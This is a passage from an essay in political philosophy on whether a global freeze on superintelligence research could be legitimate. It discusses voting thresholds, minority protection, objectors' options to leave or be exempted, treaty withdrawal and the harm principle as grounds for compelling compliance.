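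There are also limits on what an electorate of any size may decide. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, thinks that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who votes, but there must still be limits on what they vote about. The narrow freeze concerns a danger to everyone, but the broad freeze would let a worldwide majority forbid a farmer to develop a better pump for her own well, which hardly concerns everyone.

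### Counting states and counting people

In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, and important decisions need two thirds of the members voting, or 129 if all 193 vote. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 least populous members range from Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, to Chile, with about 20 million. Together they have roughly 720 million people, just under 9 per cent of humanity, and they could outvote all the other members. Any 65 states could block a decision, and the 65 least populous have about 1 per cent of the world's population.

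A majority of states can represent a minority of voters, even if all states are the same size. Suppose each government votes as most of its citizens wish, and 51 per cent of voters in 51 per cent of states want a freeze. The freeze passes even if everyone in the remaining states opposes it, although its supporters are only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 per cent, of all voters. If the supporters were bare majorities in the 129 smallest states, they would be only about 4.5 per cent of the world's people.

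A simple headcount would let a few populous countries decide. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half the world's people. If they agreed, the other 186 states couldn't outvote them. People in small countries have reason to fear this, particularly if the larger countries don't share their language or way of life. Governments would also have to enforce the freeze. And a worldwide referendum would mean little where people can't campaign freely.

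It is sensible to require a majority of both states and people. In the test cases, the freeze passes with 78 per cent of states and 70 per cent of the population. Each requirement guards against the other's worst failure, but together they make a freeze harder to adopt, which favours the status quo.

### What majority rule is good for

Saying that the majority should decide is easier than explaining why. The mathematician Kenneth May gave one reason in 1952. Suppose voters face two options and want a rule with these properties:

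- It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- If the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as an early example of using a list of plausible conditions to single out a procedure. Anyone who prefers a different rule therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions. Supporters of a two-thirds requirement, for instance, usually give up the condition that the options be treated alike.

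The theorem covers only two options, and a real vote about superintelligence would have more. Suppose a third of voters rank the narrow freeze first, regulation second and no controls third. Another third prefer regulation, then no controls, then the freeze. The rest prefer no controls, then the freeze, then regulation. Two thirds then prefer the freeze to regulation, two thirds regulation to no controls, and two thirds no controls to the freeze, so whoever decides which pair is voted on last can get any result. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* extends May's conditions to many options and finds that if each ballot carries a single vote, the option with the most votes should win. Under that rule, a worldwide freeze could pass with 34 per cent support, so organisers would do better to put the final text to a yes-or-no vote and let objectors help choose the alternative.

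Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor offered a more self-interested argument in 1969. They asked which rule you should want if you knew nothing about the issues to come or which side you would be on. You could be disappointed because others block something you support or impose something you oppose. To be disappointed as seldom as possible, you should choose simple majority rule.

An example with three voters shows why. Each is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others think. If any one of them can pass a proposal alone, each voter is disappointed 37.5 per cent of the time, because others pass proposals she opposes. If all three must agree, the figure is the same, because others block proposals she favours. If two votes are enough, it falls to 25 per cent.

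This argument relies on the assumptions that every disappointment is equally bad and that voters decide independently. If two of the three always vote together, the third loses whenever she disagrees with them, even if voters get their way often on average.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to questions that have a correct answer. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance, better than half, of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. With a 60 per cent chance each, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. If each voter's chance is below half, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows. With a 40 per cent chance each, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

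Supporters of the freeze can't assume that several billion voters must be right. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous has a correct answer, but nobody knows whether the typical voter is more likely than not to find it. Voters' errors are also correlated, and Špecián explains in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk* that random mistakes average out in a large crowd while shared ones don't. People tend to believe evidence that fits what they already think. One vote in a huge electorate also almost never changes the result, so people can vote for whatever shows loyalty to their own side.

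A freeze could make the problem worse. If it prohibits the publication of dangerous research, as the MIRI draft would, voters at each renewal will mostly depend on what one technical body tells them. If that body is wrong, a billion voters who trust it will judge little better than one juror would. Independent scientists with access to the research would help, and so would time. Arrhenius and Klas Markström, in Bowman's collection, point out that the standard theorem leaves out what people learn between the announcement of a vote and casting it. In principle, the narrow freeze gives voters five years to learn before each renewal, whereas the broad freeze has no later vote to prepare for.

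### How many should have to agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan (not the Buchanan who wrote with Keohane) and Gordon Tullock weigh two effects of requiring a larger majority. The more people who must agree to a decision, the less likely you are to have something harmful imposed on you, and under unanimity that risk disappears because you can say no. But agreement also takes more time and effort, and the last few holdouts can demand large concessions for their votes. Buchanan and Tullock recommend the majority that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the burden of reaching agreement. They see no reason why this should usually be 51 per cent, and they expect it to be higher for decisions that could hurt people badly.

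Suppose, as an invented example, that k is the share that must agree, the expected harm from being overruled is L(1 − k), and the burden of reaching agreement is D/(1 − k). As k approaches unanimity, the harm falls to zero while the burden grows without limit. Their sum is smallest when 1 − k equals the square root of D/L. The best share is therefore 50 per cent if L is 4 times D, 68 per cent if it is 10 times D, and 90 per cent if it is 100 times D. Nobody could measure L and D for a real freeze, but it is clear enough that greater harm to those overruled calls for a larger majority. The broad freeze would do them far more harm and would never end, so it should need a much larger majority than the narrow one.

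This leaves out the harm people suffer during negotiations. If a company might build a superintelligence next year, each holdout adds to the risk for everyone, so people who fear that will want to require a smaller majority.

Another approach is to compare what supporters gain with what objectors lose. Let s be the share of people who support the freeze. Suppose each supporter gains a and each objector loses b. The total gain is sa, and the total loss is (1 − s)b. The gain is larger when

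sa > (1 − s)b,

which rearranges to

s > b/(a + b).

If each objector loses as much as each supporter gains, this is ordinary majority rule. If each objector loses three times as much (b = 3a), more than 75 per cent must support the freeze. The 70 per cent in the test cases would then fall short, because it is enough only if each objector loses less than about 2.3 times what each supporter gains.

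If each supporter gains nine times what each objector loses (a = 9b), the required share is only 10 per cent. A freeze with 11 per cent support would then increase the total good, even though 89 per cent of humanity had rejected it.

That would not be majority consent. At most, the arithmetic helps to justify the freeze without making it legitimate. The result also depends entirely on who supplies a and b. Supporters will say they gain a great deal because they expect the freeze to save their lives. But if they are right, it will also save the objectors' lives, so the objectors gain too and the total would be positive even with no supporters. If the objectors are right that the danger is imaginary, the supporters gain little except peace of mind. The 10 per cent figure in effect assumes an answer to the question that people are voting on, even though it looks like a voting threshold.

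### Giving more votes to people with more at stake

A similar rule has support in voting theory. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that if a fair authority gives each person votes in proportion to how much a decision matters to her, and everyone votes for her own interest, the option with the most votes produces the greatest total well-being. If supporters have nine times as much at stake as opponents, each gets nine votes for every one of theirs, and 11 per cent of people can outvote the rest. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen argues in Bowman's collection that Rae's ignorant voter should want this rule too, once she realises that some decisions will matter to her much more than others.

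Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a similar conclusion in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*. They think that, under the all-affected principle, the weight of your vote on a decision should depend only on how much the decision affects your interests. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats this as a difficulty. If people get votes because of their interests, and those interests are unequal, it isn't obvious why the votes should be equal.

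Goodin defends one person, one vote on practical grounds. Representatives decide many matters, and someone with little at stake in one usually has more at stake in another, so people's stakes roughly balance overall. He warns that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A council set up only to run a freeze would be such a body. Someone whose main hope is a medical breakthrough couldn't make up for losing there by winning on another issue, such as fisheries, because the council wouldn't vote on other issues.

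But asking people how much they have at stake would invite them to exaggerate, as Goodin also points out. Quadratic voting is one attempt to deal with this. Each citizen gets a fixed budget of credits, and the number of votes she casts is the square root of the credits she spends, so one credit gives one vote and 100 credits give only ten. Suppose 90 people mildly favour a freeze and spend one credit each, while ten are desperate to stop it and spend 100 each. The ten win by 100 votes to 90. Špecián lists quadratic voting among many promising reforms that hardly anyone has tried outside experiments. It also works only if people have other issues to save credits for. In a single vote on the freeze, everyone would spend all their credits, and the result would be an ordinary headcount.

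For the narrow freeze, equal votes are probably the better choice. Weighting votes by stakes would require a body to decide whose lives are more at stake, and nobody knows how to give that body the legitimacy it would need. Unequal stakes still matter, but supporters can address them through compensation and the terms of the freeze.

### Whether development deserves the benefit of the default

Suppose 60 per cent of the world favours the narrow freeze. If imposing a freeze requires a two-thirds majority, development continues. If a freeze is already in place and lifting it requires a two-thirds majority, the freeze continues. The same opinions produce opposite results because a supermajority requirement protects whatever happens by default.

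Rae considered a voter who wants that protection because she thinks a bad change is worse than a bad failure to change. If she thinks it is twice as bad, the best requirement for her is a two-thirds majority. The formula above gives the same answer when b = 2a.

There is a good case for protecting development by requiring more than a bare majority to impose a freeze. A freeze is coercive, and people ordinarily shouldn't need permission to do research. A freeze that 49 per cent of humanity rejected would also be very difficult to police, since many of those people would not want to report a hidden data centre.

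"Default" can mean two things. Legally, the freeze would be the change. But the world will change much more if developers continue towards superintelligence than if they stop, and most of the people who would live with the results never agreed to that either. Constitutions often require supermajorities because some mistakes are hard to undo. A mistaken narrow freeze does real harm, some of it irreversible because patients can die waiting for a cure, but voters can end the freeze within five years. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of the freeze fear, there will be no later vote to reverse the decision to build it. On that reasoning, the developers should be the ones who need a two-thirds majority.

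Objectors can fairly reply that this takes the danger for granted, and that anyone could stop anything by imagining a catastrophe. Neither side should therefore get a large built-in advantage. Under simple majority rule, people who are unsure about the danger don't have to decide in advance which side deserves one. Supporters might reasonably accept a somewhat higher requirement at the start, say 60 per cent, because they would be creating enforcement powers that could be hard to dismantle. The broad freeze is different because it is both coercive and irreversible, so its supporters can't use the argument from reversibility. Even if 90 per cent of living people voted for it, they would be giving up a choice that belongs partly to people not yet born.

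Renewal needs its own rule. The narrow freeze comes up for a vote in years 5, 10 and 15, and it ends if its supporters lose any of them. If they have an 80 per cent chance of winning each vote, and the results are independent, the chance that the freeze lasts its full 20 years is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Requiring a two-thirds majority for renewal would lower that chance further. Renewal by simple majority seems right, perhaps with a second vote a year later before a lapse takes effect, so that a brief swing in opinion can't release a technology that nobody could then withdraw. Objectors could accept this more easily than a rule that made the freeze almost impossible to end.

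### People who lose every time

Losing a vote is easier to accept if you expect to win some others. A persistent minority can't expect that, so Christiano gives the majority less authority over it. Abizadeh goes further and denies that a system counts as democratic participation if an entrenched majority can impose laws on an entrenched minority without giving it reasons.

Under the narrow freeze, the same 30 per cent could lose the original vote and all three renewals. Their votes would have counted equally each time, but would not have changed the outcome in 20 years. This is less troubling if the minority is scattered around the world and assesses the evidence differently, because people can change their minds as the evidence changes. It is more troubling if its members share a nationality, a faith or a level of income, since they may be losing because of who they are.

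Which group is the minority depends on how you count. Rich countries have only about a sixth of the world's population, so poorer countries would outvote them if votes were counted by population. Poorer countries would have no vote in the MIRI draft's council of two governments. The ozone treaty requires separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries, which protects both groups from being a permanent minority. Supporters of the freeze could copy this rule, but it would let a group of rich states block a measure that most of humanity wanted. That is a serious drawback if those states are also the ones with the AI companies.

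The two groups also have different things at stake. Rich countries would lose far more money, because they own most of the companies and chips. But a family without a doctor could lose more well-being by going without cheap medical advice than a shareholder would if his portfolio fell by a tenth. Another chapter in Fung and Gray's collection argues that people should have a stronger claim to be included in a decision when it affects their essential interests, meaning their ability to develop and govern their lives. On that view, the family has a much stronger claim than the shareholder.

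Compensation is one way to test whether supporters are taking such losses seriously. Suppose 80 people each gain 1 from a freeze and 20 each lose 3. If each supporter gave up 0.75, that would cover the objectors' total loss of 60 and leave each supporter with a gain of 0.25. If the objectors each lost 5, their total loss would be 100, and the supporters couldn't cover it from their total gain of 80, despite having four fifths of the votes. Real gains and losses will never be this neat, because survival can't be measured like money. Still, if a coalition says the freeze is worth an enormous amount to it and then refuses to pay for clinics in the countries that lose most, those countries have a reason to doubt its claim.

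### The case for democratic control of existential risk

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that leaving these decisions to experts, as many people who worry about extinction would prefer, is itself dangerous. The researchers who study existential risk are a small group, clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and they depend heavily on a few very rich donors. Much of their best-known work assumes that a good future has far more technology and far more people. Most of humanity has never been asked about this assumption and probably doesn't share it. Cremer and Kemp think such assumptions affect which risks researchers notice and which remedies they consider.

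Cremer and Kemp complain that the field has dismissed moratoria too quickly. Researchers often treat dangerous inventions as inevitable and, like Bostrom, would rather change the order in which inventions arrive. Cremer and Kemp see no reason to think such a delicate task is easier than a ban. They cite the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area.

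Cremer and Kemp give three arguments for democracy. The future of the species belongs to everyone, so leaving people out needs a compelling reason. Diverse groups also judge hard problems better than groups of similar experts do, according to work by Lu Hong, Scott Page and Hélène Landemore. Finally, voters can act as a check, because they are unlikely to tolerate a policy that might kill a large part of the electorate. Cremer and Kemp would send proposals for reducing risk to deliberative assemblies, and then to a wider pool of ordinary citizens for approval.

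Cremer and Kemp worry just as much about what governments do in the name of safety. Leaders who declare an emergency tend to gather power and keep it. For example, fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let one person order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is some evidence against Bostrom's idea of a superpower imposing safety by force, though a worldwide freeze is very different from a response to a natural disaster. It also supports giving the narrow freeze a fixed term, since emergency powers that expire are harder to keep.

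The weakest part of Cremer and Kemp's argument is the claim that democracies judge better. Diversity helps only when people make different mistakes. Porter and Gibbons, who share the worry about extinction, cited voters' ignorance and politicians' short horizons in reaching nearly the opposite conclusion. The successes Cremer and Kemp list, such as preventing famines and avoiding wars, mostly concern harms that voters already understood. Elections alone are evidently a weak safeguard, since an elected president can order a nuclear launch.

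Cremer and Kemp's evidence that citizens are cautious also needs careful interpretation. There is little public support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended strong measures. But they acknowledge the common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If the complaint is justified, caution can lead voters to reject useful technology along with dangerous technology, and some of them might prefer the broad freeze to the narrow one. Caution isn't guaranteed either, since a country at war, or one that hoped for cures, might vote to go ahead. Anyone who wants democratic control because they expect it to produce a freeze should consider whether they would still want it if they lost the vote.

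A world assembly would also be harder to build than a national one. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random worldwide, about 178 would come from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. Nearly half of the UN's members could expect less than one seat. Even if 52 per cent of the world favoured a freeze, there would be about a one in ten chance that the assembly started with more opponents than supporters.

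These are reasons to use an assembly for advice and scrutiny and leave the binding decision to a wider vote. They don't justify letting experts decide instead. Experts can estimate the chance that a superintelligence would escape control, and voters should give weight to their estimates. But experts have no special knowledge of how many years of medical progress a stranger ought to give up to reduce that chance.

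## Decide whether objectors may leave or be exempt

Some people will lose any vote on a freeze. In most organisations, they could then leave. If a tennis club member loses a vote and chooses not to resign, the others may fairly assume that she can accept the result. Exit means getting out of a rule's reach by moving, seceding or withdrawing from a treaty, which is impossible when the rule covers everyone everywhere. Supporters of a freeze therefore have to decide whether to create a way out, and whether the freeze could last if they did.

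### Staying because you can't leave

Locke's argument that residents tacitly consent to their government depends on their being free to leave. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that even someone lodging in a territory for a week or travelling on its highway is obliged to obey its government, but only until he leaves. A man who has never expressly joined a state may give up his land there and join another, or help found a new one wherever he can find "free and unpossessed" land. Locke thought people had done this throughout history, and that small states had multiplied "as long as there was room enough".

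The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that most people have no such choice. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't freely leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying on board doesn't show that the man freely accepts the captain's authority.

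Hume's peasant can't leave his country because he is poor and knows no foreign language. An objector to a worldwide freeze would have nowhere to go even if she were rich and spoke many languages. The MIRI draft treaty provides asylum for whistleblowers who report forbidden work and for their families. A researcher who wants to do that work can't get asylum anywhere, because no member state could allow it.

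She is more like the subjects of another ruler in Hume's essay, a prince who forbids emigration. Hume thought such a prince might have a good reason, such as preventing his country from emptying, and that his subjects would still owe him allegiance. But he said the law plainly took away their freedom to choose. Likewise, supporters of a freeze may have an excellent reason for not letting anyone leave, but they can't then claim that people stay under it voluntarily.

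Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but so rare that governments must usually rest on something else. He didn't conclude that this made them illegitimate. Likewise, the lack of exit removes one argument for the freeze without showing that the freeze is illegitimate. Its legitimacy then depends more on the other arguments, such as the natural duty of justice and the equal vote.

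### Whether more voice can make up for it

People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave it, or they can complain and try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and observed that easy exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks, he argued, because the customers who would have complained most effectively had switched. By that reasoning, preventing objectors from leaving a freeze might improve it, since the governments and scientists who most disliked it would have to stay and argue for better terms.

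But Hirschman also thought that people listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could leave. If the United States threatened to abandon a freeze, every other member would want to know how to persuade it to stay, but hardly any would need to respond to the same threat from Moldova. A treaty that formally barred both countries from leaving would not remove this difference, because everyone would know which of them could leave anyway.

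The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on Hirschman to argue against putting a right to secede into a constitution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* entry, he feared that minorities would threaten to leave instead of trying to persuade the majority, which would give them something close to a veto. Allen Buchanan, who devised the standard for global institutions with Keohane, answered that a constitution can make leaving possible but slow by requiring special majorities and waiting periods, as Ethiopia's does. He added that an escape clause may persuade cautious members to join a new union. These are good replies where a union can survive an occasional departure. But if one developer outside the freeze could endanger everybody, hurdles would make a departure less likely without reducing the harm it could do.

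Supporters of the narrow freeze could give objectors more say without that risk. They could let objecting states choose some of the scientists on the technical body, require the majority to answer objections in writing, and allow a minority to call an early vote. If a fifth of the UN's members (39 of 193) could call such a vote once in each five-year period, the 43 refusing states could do it on their own.

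Having a say in the rule would help objectors who might change the majority's mind, but it would do much less for a persistent minority. No amount of influence would let a man with an incurable disease live under a different rule now, as leaving might have. Under the broad freeze, having a say would be nearly useless, because there is no procedure for ending the freeze even if objectors win the argument.

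### Communities that people can leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick bases a political ideal on the freedom to leave. He lists a few dozen very different people, including Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Frank Sinatra and Picasso, and adds "you, and your parents". He thinks no single kind of life could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, and nobody can force others to join or stop them from leaving. An introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) calls this a "meta-utopia", in which many sorts of community can exist.

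Under this framework, people who want the broad freeze could found towns that give up advanced technology forever, much as Amish communities already refuse a good deal of it. Members who grew tired of the life could move away, and no town could impose the freeze on another.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a similar picture in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He imagines society as a group of islands, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. For him, the basic freedom is freedom of association, which includes the freedom to leave. The blog essay *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that Kukathas rejects Nozick's claim that the framework amounts to a minimal state. Kukathas wants even less authority over the islands than Nozick does, and would not hold them all to one standard of justice.

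A country that refuses the freeze may not be just one more island, because Nozick's framework includes a state that stops communities from attacking each other and protects people's right to leave. A community that trains a superintelligence exposes others to a risk but doesn't attack them. *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Reason's review of Nozick's book, treats risky acts by people who have never accepted the state's authority as the crucial cases for his theory. Nozick holds that a state may coerce people who haven't consented only to enforce moral prohibitions that anyone would be permitted to enforce. He allows these to include bans on some risky activities, if those who lose by the ban are compensated.

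Kukathas would also find such a community hard to defend, since toleration must be mutual. He has more trouble explaining who would stop it, because his islands have no strong common authority.

Both theories can also justify refusing an exemption for superintelligence on their own terms. They tolerate strange and even unpleasant communities because people can leave them, but nobody on another island can escape a superintelligence. If the danger is real, a state that rejects the freeze and claims a right to exit denies that right to everyone else. Otherwise, the others should leave it alone as they would any ordinary island. Most inventions that the broad freeze forbids pose no such danger, and neither Nozick nor Kukathas would let a majority of islands ban them everywhere.

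### Seceding from the rule

Philosophers who write about secession disagree mainly about whether a group must have suffered an injustice before it may leave. On Buchanan's "remedial right" theory, it must. He compares secession to revolution and treats it as a last resort against serious and persistent wrongs, of which he lists three:

- large-scale violations of basic human rights, such as genocide
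- unjust annexation, as when the Soviet Union took the Baltic states
- repeated violation of agreements that gave a group self-government within the state.

The rival "primary right" theories allow secession even without injustice. One version, which Speetzen and Wellman call a choice theory in *Choice Theories of Secession*, holds that some groups may secede at their own discretion. Christopher Wellman requires that a majority in the territory vote to leave, and that both the new state and the remaining state be able to perform a state's basic functions.

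Being denied superintelligence is hard to fit into Buchanan's list of injustices. A patient who dies waiting for a cure has lost something very important, but governments also delay cures when they cut research budgets, and few people would call that a violation of basic human rights on the scale of genocide. Supporters might commit a listed injustice while running the freeze, for instance by jailing researchers without trial. They might also promise a state its own supervised laboratory and then repeatedly refuse to let it operate, which would resemble a broken promise of self-government.

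The broad freeze would give objectors a much stronger claim. If a new disease appeared, the freeze would forbid anyone to develop a vaccine. A government that let large numbers of its people die because it wouldn't allow them to save themselves would surely be violating their basic rights.

Wellman's theory sounds much friendlier to objectors, but his third condition is a serious obstacle to leaving the narrow freeze. If one developer outside would make the freeze fail, the states left inside could no longer protect their people's lives, which is a state's most basic work. Leaving the broad freeze to make better water pumps would have no such effect, and on Wellman's view a majority in any territory could do it.

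The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry would restrict leavers further. It criticises Wellman for ignoring everyone outside the two sides of a separation. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove first that they were victims. But Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off a war. The entry argues that there is no right to secede when the danger to outsiders is that high, because other states have no duty to stand aside. Even extreme injustice might not create the right if secession were likely to cause nuclear war. A state treated badly under the freeze could therefore be entitled to redress but not to build a superintelligence.

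Weltman (2018), not to be confused with the Wellman of the choice theory, reaches similar results more directly in *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*. He holds that a group may secede only if seceding is better from a cosmopolitan point of view, which also considers people outside the group. That would rule out leaving the narrow freeze if the danger is real, but permit leaving most of the broad one.

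Even a successful secession would accomplish little. Suppose a region of an accepting state rejects the freeze, votes for independence, and every other state recognizes it. The freeze would still apply to it as the world's 194th state. Its people would gain only a government that objected on their behalf and, where states vote, a vote of their own.

The political philosopher Anna Stilz has a more promising recommendation for minorities who fundamentally reject the purposes of their state. She thinks their alienation deserves a response as long as their aims are compatible with basic justice, but that this should usually be more self-government inside the state. Under a freeze, that would mean some form of partial exit.

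### Withdrawing from the treaty

States can leave most arms treaties. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. The article doesn't require a departing member to give back anything it acquired while it belonged.

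North Korea, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, is the only state to have announced that it was leaving. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived that notice and claimed that it had only one more day to wait. The other members have never formally agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea kept the reactor and the plutonium plant it had run as a member, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days, but North Korea has continued to build and test weapons.

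This is a bad precedent for a freeze on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties weren't enough to stop North Korea. Their draft would make a departing state surrender its chips, which they say goes further than anything they readily find in past treaties. They also mention stricter options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put important equipment in third countries, where others could seize it if the owner withdrew.

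A state that withdrew would give up its membership but still be bound by the ban. The drafters have an understandable reason for this, but it makes a member's decision to stay weak evidence of consent, since leaving would only worsen its position by taking away its vote.

A real right to withdraw would be very risky, even if few states wanted to use it. Suppose ten members could build a superintelligence, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving during the 20 years. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In practice, one departure would give the others a reason to leave, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

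A long notice period might make withdrawal less destabilising. With five years' notice, a state that lost a renewal vote would at least know when it would be free, and the others would have time to change its mind or prepare defences. But its rivals would also know the date, and any that feared being left behind could give notice the same week, so they would all start racing at the same time. In the meantime, the leavers could train engineers and plan data centres without breaking any rule. Requiring them to surrender their chips before leaving would delay the race, but then the objector would again gain very little.

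### Exemptions and supervised zones

A supervised research zone would let objectors do some of the forbidden work in a place that inspectors control. Scientists could keep their skills, and a country that doubted the danger could help test whether it was right. Smallpox is a rough precedent, since two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus under inspection by the World Health Organization. But keeping the virus for research is risky. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, it infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham.

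Doctors contained that outbreak, but supporters of the narrow freeze don't believe that anyone could contain a superintelligence, so a zone where people might build one would defeat the purpose even if the inspectors did everything right. People could also leave the zone knowing better training methods, or the host government could expel the inspectors and keep the equipment. In a safer zone, researchers would study existing models and train new ones only well below the dangerous level. The MIRI draft already allows monitored training between its two computing thresholds, and its technical body could test the resulting models to see whether the limits were still low enough. Such a zone would give objectors who want to understand AI much of what they want, but it would offer nothing to those who want superintelligence.

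Exemptions for narrow uses would help a different group, the people who care about a particular benefit. A hospital could develop a system that reads scans, and a carmaker could keep improving its software. The main weakness is that a company might train a general-purpose model on a lot of medical data and call it medical, much as Japan continued whaling in the name of science. Inspectors would have to test what a system could do outside its declared use. Each exemption would also create an industry with an interest in stretching it, so it should expire unless its holders can show they have kept to its terms.

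Some objectors might accept a freeze if they were excused from helping to enforce it. Countries at war have often excused pacifists from fighting because the army could manage without them. A freeze could likewise work even if some states that obeyed the ban declined to pay for its enforcement, spy for it or join in penalties. The MIRI draft partly allows for this, since it encourages members to help detect dangerous work in outside states but doesn't oblige them to. Such an exemption would spare objectors from forcing others to obey a rule they think is wrong. If too many states asked for it, the willing ones would run short of inspectors, though that is a much smaller danger than an unsupervised laboratory.

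Objectors who settled in space, which resembles Locke's empty land, would still be subject to government authority. Hume wrote that people who left home to settle an uninhabited region might dream of recovering their freedom, but would soon find their prince still claiming them as subjects. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has roughly the same effect. No state may claim territory in space, but governments must authorise and supervise what their citizens do there, and they keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register and the people aboard. A government could withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, but the settlers themselves couldn't.

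Distance wouldn't make the rest of us safe either. A radio signal from Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so a superintelligence there could send signals to our computers within half an hour. Settlers could live by their own rules in almost everything else under the narrow freeze, but the broad freeze would stop them from ever reaching Mars, because settling it requires a lot of technology that doesn't exist yet.

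### How much exit each freeze can allow

If the danger is what supporters say it is, the narrow freeze can't let anyone out of its central ban on building superintelligence. But a treaty would also impose other rules, and objectors should be able to opt out of those wherever inspectors have another way to check on them. A state that dislikes a cap on chip production, for example, could accept closer monitoring of its chips instead. Supporters would also owe objectors the additional voice described above, and they would have to keep the promised end date, because that is the only way out open to everyone. Since the freeze could last up to 20 years, someone who is 80 when it starts probably wouldn't live to see it end. That is a reason to give the old and the seriously ill early access to whatever the exemptions produce.

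The broad freeze has no end date, and its supporters have no good reason to keep people who want to develop harmless things under it. They could try to fix this by exempting those people. Farmers, hospitals and whole countries would then leave, and only those who liked the general halt would remain under it. Everyone else would face a ban on the dangerous technologies alone, so the broad freeze would become much more like the narrow one.

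## Weigh the case for compelling objectors, and set its terms

Even with generous exemptions, some objectors will get none and go ahead anyway, and somebody will have to stop them. Theories of consent and its substitutes were attempts to show that these objectors have a duty to comply. Self-defence is a simpler argument, because it doesn't depend on what they owe to any institution. Nobody needs an attacker's consent to restrain him. If building a superintelligence puts everyone's life at risk, the people it endangers may be entitled to stop it on the same grounds.

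### Stopping people who endanger others

John Stuart Mill gave this argument its best-known form in 1859. His harm principle holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good isn't a sufficient reason. Mill thought society could act on a definite risk of harm, before any damage occurred. If a laboratory's superintelligence might kill other people, building it isn't solely the laboratory's business. But someone who invents a better hearing aid endangers nobody, so the harm principle doesn't support the broad freeze.

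Mill also didn't think every harm justifies compulsion, which limits the grounds for the narrow freeze. He thought society should let people compete openly for jobs, even though whoever wins a job harms the others who wanted it. Scher and colleagues note that people who don't fear losing control of AI might still support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment. Mass unemployment may be a good reason to regulate AI, but it doesn't justify compelling an objector in the way that a threat to other people's lives does.

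Mill warned that governments abuse the power to prevent harm more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Poison has innocent uses, so he wanted shops to keep selling it but to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. A register of AI chips follows the same idea. Mill would have let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would have punished a man for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that standard, a freeze could forbid publishing a working method for training a superintelligence, but not publishing an article arguing for building one.

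It is still unclear how large a risk must be before others may stop it. Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance at all is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) entry reports Nozick's doubt that we can solve this by ignoring chances below some limit. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a pin violates them. Since they don't ignore tiny harms, they have no obvious basis for ignoring tiny probabilities.

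Nozick relied heavily on compensation. He saw that letting people take risks with others as long as they pay for any damage would leave everyone living in fear of the dangers that others were free to create. Superintelligence raises a more basic problem, because if the worst happened, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Nozick allows some bans on risky activities, and compensation plays a different part in them. If people forbid an epileptic to drive, they should help with his taxi fares, because driving is an ordinary part of life and he may never have hurt anyone. They owe nothing to a man who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a firm that wants to use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. A laboratory trying to build a superintelligence resembles the firm, but a chip engineer whose research becomes illegal is more like the epileptic, because earning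 a living at one's trade is also an ordinary part of life.

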